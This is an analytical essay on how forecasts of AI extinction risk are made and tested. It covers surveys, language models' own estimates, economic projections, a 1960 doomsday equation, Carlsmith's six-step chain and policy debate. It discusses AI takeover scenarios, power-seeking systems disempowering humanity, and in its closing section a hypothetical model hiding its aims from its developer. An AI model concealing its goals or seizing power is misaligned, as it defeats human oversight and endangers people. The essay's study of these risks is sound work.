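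The highest estimates come from people who work on preventing such disasters. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with a range of 5 to 95 percent. Their median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2033.

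The question didn't mention AI, so these figures also cover nuclear war and every other cause. More importantly, people who consider the danger tiny rarely make a career of preventing it, so a high average was almost guaranteed. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas and had given them essays promoting those ideas. The organisers replied that many attendees had formed their views long before and that they disagreed about a lot. The survey is still useful for learning what this group believes.

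### Why 241 language models count as far fewer opinions

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. In 88 percent of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

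Such close agreement is not impressive, because the models did not reach their answers separately. Developers trained them on much of the same writing, probably including news reports about Grace's survey, and then trained them to give answers that people find acceptable. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

Statisticians have a formula for how much such opinions are worth. If n people make guesses and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent guesses:

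n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ were 0.5, 241 models would provide about as much information as two independent ones (241/121 ≈ 2). If ρ were 0.9, they would provide little more than a single model would.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Kauk considers whether capable models might understand something about their own abilities, but the study can't establish this. They may just have learned more from what worried people have written. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together than those of older models, but no higher.

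### Why the figures differ so much

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| Language models | 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 10% |
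| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

An estimate can be several times higher if it counts disempowerment as well as extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of leading to literal extinction. Someone who agreed with him and thought a takeover 25 percent likely would put extinction at only about 6 percent. That person could give the safety leaders' median answer to a question that includes disempowerment, and an answer close to the tournament experts' to a question about extinction alone.

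Estimates are higher still for smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged the AI risks they knew best from a list of 24. For 18 of the 24, they gave an average chance of at least 10 percent that the risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. It fell to about 12 percent when the experts assumed practical precautions.

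But a catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (less than a thousandth of the world's annual output), or equally serious damage to something like democracy. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. The tournament's forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had a 10 percent chance and all were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. If a single event would trigger all of them, the chance would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which case was closer to the truth, and they warn that the risks are probably connected.

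Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1 percent" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version included examples of rare events, which probably contributed to the difference. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, who already had opinions. But even a much smaller effect could change a 3 percent estimate considerably.

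People's answers also depend on which arguments they have heard. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue resources and survival. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried, and they tended to regard AI as a tool that people could always switch off.

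Learning the arguments might make people worry, or people who already worry might go looking for arguments. The sample was also small. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

A Harvard event in March 2026 provides better evidence that the arguments themselves change minds. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the views of 89 audience members before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten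 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The audience started out ten times as pessimistic as the AI researchers, presumably because people who attend a talk about human extinction are already worried. They were also asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which rules out some of the ways humanity might be saved. Some may have felt they should agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Still, newcomers changed their views more in an hour than the tournament's participants did in four months of debate. Surveys of people who have never thought about extinction may therefore partly reflect the views of whoever spoke to them most recently.

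### What economists expect from very capable AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked similar groups about growth and jobs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 very accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The respondents first judged how far AI would advance by 2030.

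In the study's "moderate" scenario, AI can finish programming tasks that would take a person five days and can run a laboratory with some human help. In the "rapid" scenario, it can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent. *Introducing LEAP* reports that another expert panel gave a similar rapid scenario a 23 percent chance, though one reader argued that it misreported the question.

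Despite these expectations, the median respondent in each group forecast American growth of only 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the roughly 2 percent that government agencies and companies usually predict. Even when Karger and colleagues told experts to assume rapid progress, the experts forecast growth of only about 4 percent.

The effect on work would be larger. Economists expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. They attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects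 of AI*.

Economists would raise their growth forecasts by only a percentage point or so if they became certain of rapid AI progress, so doubt about that progress isn't the main reason they expect calm. Karger and colleagues confirmed this statistically. Most of the experts' disagreement comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less comes from different beliefs about how soon it will arrive.

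The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little:

- Companies took decades to benefit fully from electricity, cars and personal computers.
- Where some of the work still needs people, they limit how much everything else can speed up.
- Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build.
- Ageing populations, trade wars and lower immigration could cancel out part of the gain.
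- No rich country has ever sustained growth of 10 percent or more.

These are good reasons to expect modest growth in 2030, but weaker reasons to expect it in 2050. By then, companies would have had 20 years to use AI that was already as good as a chief executive, and that AI could have designed and managed many of the power stations and factories. The argument from history has a similar weakness, because no earlier machine could do nearly all industrial tasks.

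The main disagreement is probably about the tasks that will be left to humans. In Korinek and Suh's model, these tasks largely determine whether growth is explosive or ordinary. The rapid scenario, in which AI beats all humans at many tasks, is compatible with either result. An economist who thinks that lawyers, nurses and voters will insist on dealing with people can reasonably forecast 4 percent growth.

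The economists were also less certain than their medians suggest. For 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, their 80 percent ranges were 1 to 7 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation. Even the pessimistic ends would mean stagnation rather than collapse, and the top of the growth range is far below the growth in *AI 2027*.

### Whether anyone asked about both disasters

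None of these studies asked how likely the human and economic disasters are to happen together. In the economic study, extinction came up only in the explanations some respondents gave for their answers, which mentioned war, social collapse or existential risk as extreme possibilities. A few others wrote that the United States might no longer exist, so forecasting its GDP would make little sense. The tournament had separate questions about extinction and about employment in rich countries. The Delphi study included deaths and financial losses in the same definition, but either one was enough to meet it.

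The chance that both extinction and economic collapse happen can't be worked out from separate estimates of each. If a survey found a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of an economic collapse while people were still alive, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 5 percent. It would be zero if extinction could only follow a boom, as in *AI 2027*, and 5 percent if extinction could only follow a collapse.

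Nobody knows what most researchers who fear extinction expect to happen to the economy first. A survey could find out by asking them to suppose that AI had killed everyone in 2040, and then to forecast growth and unemployment in 2039. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that both were fairly normal, and Kokotajlo that growth was spectacular. The economists and AI researchers surveyed so far were mostly different people, so it is usually impossible to compare one person's answers about extinction and the economy.

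### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had been settled by events, including four about how well AI would perform on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results with the probabilities that participants had given them in 2022:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
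|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups had expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off.

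Both groups, however, overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would take out of the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen.

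Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a company leader promised something within six months, the best guess was that it would take six to 18 months.

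Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but his predictions were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year before that.

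AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI solved one of these, about how fluids flow, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, about 28 years before the median date. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw this kind of progress, though Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

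Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, although Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events overall had moved more slowly than in their scenario.

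In a survey at the start of 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI tests but too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way of tracking something close to the *AI 2027* view of the world, so its respondents may have been unusually ready to expect fast progress.

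### What underestimating AI implies about extinction

Faster progress should make anyone who had relied on slow progress more worried. How much more depends on what they think a superintelligence would do. Leaving aside weaker AI, the risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction if there is a superintelligence)

Two superforecasters could have reached the same 0.38 percent forecast in 2022 by different reasoning, in which case the same news should now leave them with very different estimates. One might have thought that superintelligence had a 38 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and would then have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Becoming certain that it would arrive would raise that person's estimate to only 1 percent. The other might have multiplied 3.8 percent by 10 percent, and the same certainty would raise that person's estimate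 to 10 percent.

The settled questions bear almost entirely on the first probability. A gold medal in mathematics shows that AI is improving quickly, but not whether a superintelligence would want to kill people or be able to reach the last survivors. The experts' better record of predicting AI test results is a reason to trust them over superforecasters on the pace of progress, but a much weaker reason to accept their 3 percent estimate.

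The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short term gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, and found almost no correlation. This is a crude test, because the accuracy scores cover everything from hydrogen prices to AI, and someone could be excellent at predicting AI but poor at predicting energy.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. However, many of the same people had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

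## Why the forecasts are hard to test

Forecasters can check their predictions about a mathematics medal or a company's revenue by waiting a few years and looking up the result. Most forecasts of the end of humanity can't be checked this way because they have no date. One dated forecast came due on 13 November 2026.

### The 1960 forecast of an infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, calculated that the number of people on Earth would reach infinity that day. Their equation was:

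N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population in year t, and 2026.87 is mid-November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7 percent.

In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so the population never reaches infinity. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that people who can communicate get better at surviving as their numbers grow, so their growth rate rises. In their equation, each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. Starting in 2016, the population would double in about five years. Starting at the end of 2025, it would double in less than six months.

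| Year | Equation | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The equation's population forecast was 10 percent too low for 1975 and 13 percent too high for 2000, which is impressive for a forecast made in 1960. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still above the forecast in 1994. For 2020, the equation gave more than three times the real population.

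Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, but that margin doesn't account for the forecast's error. Moving doomsday to 2032 and leaving the other constants unchanged would still give about 15 billion people for 2020.

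The 1960 forecast extrapolated from 3 billion people to infinity, yet it looked unusually safe at the time. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that, measured in years, they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 30 years.

The equation failed because people began to have fewer children. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s and that the birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance that the population will peak this century.

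Cohen's criticism that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing smaller families is true of the equation but not of the paper, which ends by proposing to halve the birth rate. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who never expected doomsday in 2026. He wanted to show that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself, and that people should act before the planet's limits force them to.

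The forecast was therefore conditional on growth continuing as before. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is conditional too, so if nobody builds a superintelligence, humanity's survival won't show that they were wrong.

### From population to world output

Later researchers applied similar mathematics to the world's total output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. In the model's median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman didn't take this literally, but he thought it showed that growth might be less stable than it has looked for the past century.

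Alexander (2019), in *1960*, connects the two curves. For most of history, better technology supported more people, and more people invented more technology. This loop weakened when population growth slowed in the 1960s. AI could revive it if companies could add researchers by paying to run more copies of a model. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits this idea, but a single doubling doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating toward infinity.

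In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an explosion, including accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. He concluded that it was not near. His tests need repeating because his data end before ChatGPT came out, but they avoid the weakness in the population forecast because they check whether the mechanism behind the curve is operating, as well as how the curve has fitted so far.

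### Why extinction estimates have no track record

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. America has had 12 recessions since 1948, about one every six or seven years, so an economist can make a sensible guess about next year from that alone. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, because there are no past cases to count. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, contrasts p(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, for which there is a century of accident records, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right about the missing data, but a danger can be large even when it has no base rate, as was true of atomic bombing in 1940.

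It is also often unclear what would make a forecast correct. Samuel Marks of Anthropic warned of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. If AI helped a dictator seize and hold power for 50 years, Marks and his critics could both claim to have been right.

Even a precise forecast of extinction would be almost impossible to score. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a 10 percent forecast scores 0.01, a 1 percent forecast scores 0.0001, and a forecast of zero scores 0. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. A forecaster who cares only about their score should therefore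 always answer zero, whatever they believe.

Survival is weak evidence as well. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance in the next ten years, another gives it 1 percent, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten safe years, the reader's confidence in the more worried forecaster should be:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 47.6 percent

Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two forecasts, one that puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10 percent and one that puts it at 1 percent. If humanity survives the decade, the odds on the higher forecast move only from 50–50 to about 48–52. If both forecasters repeated their estimates every decade, it would take about 230 years of survival for the odds to reach nine to one in favor of the lower forecast. Higher estimates are easier to test. Soares thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that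 humans will be gone in ten years. If the reader instead gave equal weight to a 50 percent forecast and a 1 percent forecast, ten years of survival would reduce their confidence in the 50 percent forecast from 50 to 34 percent.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because people will presumably still be alive to check them, but they have hardly any track record yet either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no settled forecasts against which to measure anyone's accuracy. People with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts also change quickly. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people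 at every task moved 13 years earlier.

A warning can also change the outcome. If governments signed a treaty because of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and nothing terrible happened, critics could say the danger had never existed, and supporters could say the treaty had worked. A warning can instead bring the danger closer. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Yudkowsky's early predictions helped inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found the companies he now wants to stop.

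### What happens when forecasters multiply premises

Some forecasters break the prediction into steps that readers can judge one at a time. The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI that seeks power. He estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that plans ahead and outperforms them at important work | 65% |
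| Companies and governments have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

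The method shows where people disagree. Someone who accepts everything except the claim about safe AI can change that number and see how the result changes. But because the probabilities are multiplied, small changes to each step can greatly change the result. Six steps at 65 percent each give about 8 percent, and six at 90 percent give about 53 percent. A reader might struggle to say whether 65 or 75 percent better describes their view of any single step, yet choosing 75 throughout would more than double the result, to 18 percent.

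Multiplication also goes wrong if the steps depend on each other and the numbers don't allow for it. If people gave each step a separate probability, without assuming the earlier ones, the chance of all six could lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Probability of each step | If the steps are independent | If they may depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8% | 0 to 65% |
| 75% | 18% | 0 to 75% |
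| 90% | 53% | 40 to 90% |

Carlsmith avoids this in principle by making each number conditional on the steps before it, but people find that hard to do in practice. Someone judging the fifth step has to imagine a world where companies have already released dangerous AI and it has done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, people have turned out to be worse at controlling AI than most readers now expect, so a takeover should also seem more likely than it does today. A reader who doesn't adjust for this will give too low a number.

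The statistician Nate Silver seems to have made a similar mistake in August 2015, when he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, that gave Trump about a 2 percent chance. One event can't refute a 2 percent forecast, but a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, which improves his odds in the later ones.

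A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's chain leaves out people using AI to make biological weapons, and a gradual loss of human influence to AI that follows instructions. If a second, independent route also had a 5 percent chance, the total would be 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 percent. But his chain ends with disempowerment. An estimate for extinction would be lower, because it would need another step in which the AI kills the last isolated survivors.

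Yudkowsky and Soares in effect reverse this calculation, because they think many things would all have to go right for people to survive a superintelligence. If there were six such requirements, each with a 65 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 8 percent and the chance of disaster 92 percent. A forecaster can therefore use the same numbers to make extinction look unlikely or nearly certain, depending on whether they list the steps to disaster or the steps to safety.

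### Whether governments should use p(doom)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think these problems make the numbers useless for governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but no comparable theory exists for superintelligence. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They think a democratic government shouldn't restrict what people do because of a guess that reasonable people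 can reject, and should prefer measures that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Supporters of using probabilities reply that a government's decisions imply one even if it never states it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1,000 per person and would halve the risk of extinction. If a life is worth $10 million, as American policymakers assume, the measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.02 percent. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the measure is acting as though the risk is lower than that.

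This reply correctly shows that some decisions need much less precision than others, but it doesn't show that anybody knows the risk. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is far above 0.02 percent, so the cheap measure is worth its cost on every estimate from the surveys. If the measure cost $50,000 per person instead, the threshold would be 1 percent. It would then be worth its cost on the tournament experts' estimate of 3 percent but not on the superforecasters', and there is no good way to tell which group is right. The claim that the measure would halve the risk is also a guess, and just as hard to test.

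So the two sides mostly disagree about expensive measures, such as a treaty that stops the development of more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule would rule out almost all of these, because few would be worth having if the risk were negligible. That gives the benefit of the doubt to the companies building AI. Someone who is equally unsure about the risk, but thinks the companies should have to prove their products safe first, could reach the opposite conclusion.

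Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners make detailed plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This works well for emergency plans, which cost little. But planners can't prepare for everything, and deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for still requires rough judgements of probability.

### What past doomsday predictions show

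Another way to judge the warnings is to look at earlier predictions of the end of the world. Shendruk collected about 280 dated ones, starting with a Jewish sect's belief that the revolt against Rome in 66 to 70 was the final battle. All of them failed. In most, God was the destroyer, so they have little in common with an argument about how companies train AI.

Palladium's history of technological doomsdays is a closer comparison. After the First World War, politicians and writers across the West came to expect new weapons to destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said in 1932 that air forces would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy whole cities in the Second World War, but the war killed about 7 percent of Europeans, roughly the same proportion as the Thirty Years' War had killed with pikes and muskets in the 17th century.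 Later generations feared nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of minerals, pollution and global warming. Palladium argues that in each case intellectuals showed that a catastrophe was possible in principle, then activists and journalists skipped the practical difficulties and told the public it was coming soon. People usually lost interest after 20 or 30 years.

Past failed predictions are a good reason to check whether anyone has skipped a step in the argument about AI, but they are a poor way to calculate a probability because the result depends almost entirely on which failures we count. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. That is 0.35 percent with Shendruk's 280 failures and 11 percent with the seven technological fears above.

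The count would also look the same if some of the warnings had been sensible. A prediction of extinction that came true would leave nobody to add it to the list, so anyone looking back will find only failures. Some of the predictions never had a proper test, because no large nuclear war has taken place. Others described real problems that people then fixed, for example by installing filters in factories and banning the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Palladium concedes that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and that people are surely closer to an apocalypse than they were in 1918, and it recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

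### Which earlier events forecasters could score

Forecasters can make testable predictions about the steps that would come before a disaster. The most useful predictions are those on which worried and unworried forecasters disagree. Suppose the worried group gives a 60 percent chance, and the unworried group 20 percent, that by the end of 2028 investigators will catch a leading AI model that has hidden its aims from its developer for six months. If this happened, a reader who had been undecided should become 75 percent confident that the worried group is right. If it didn't, that confidence should fall to 33 percent. The reader would learn far more from either result than from ten years of survival. The test is imperfect, because a model that hid its aims well enough would never be caught.

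Sarma and colleagues propose that governments should reconsider their plans if an AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if AI carries out more than half of AI research. These events would test only predictions about the pace of progress, as would the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027.

Scientists in other fields could test the physical steps, since in many of these stories, as Benthall points out, a virus or a nuclear weapon kills people. Virologists can study how far a disease could spread among isolated communities. Engineers could forecast when a power station or a chip factory will first run for a year without human staff, which would show whether Cotra or Lee is closer to right about how long AI will need people.

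The economic predictions are the easiest to score, since governments publish the relevant figures every month. By July 2027 we will know whether American unemployment is rising as steeply as in the Citrini scenario. Growth figures can also help distinguish between some of the extinction scenarios. If the American economy were still growing at 2 percent in 2030, that would count heavily against a robot boom like the one in *AI 2027*, but hardly at all against Yudkowsky's sudden takeover.
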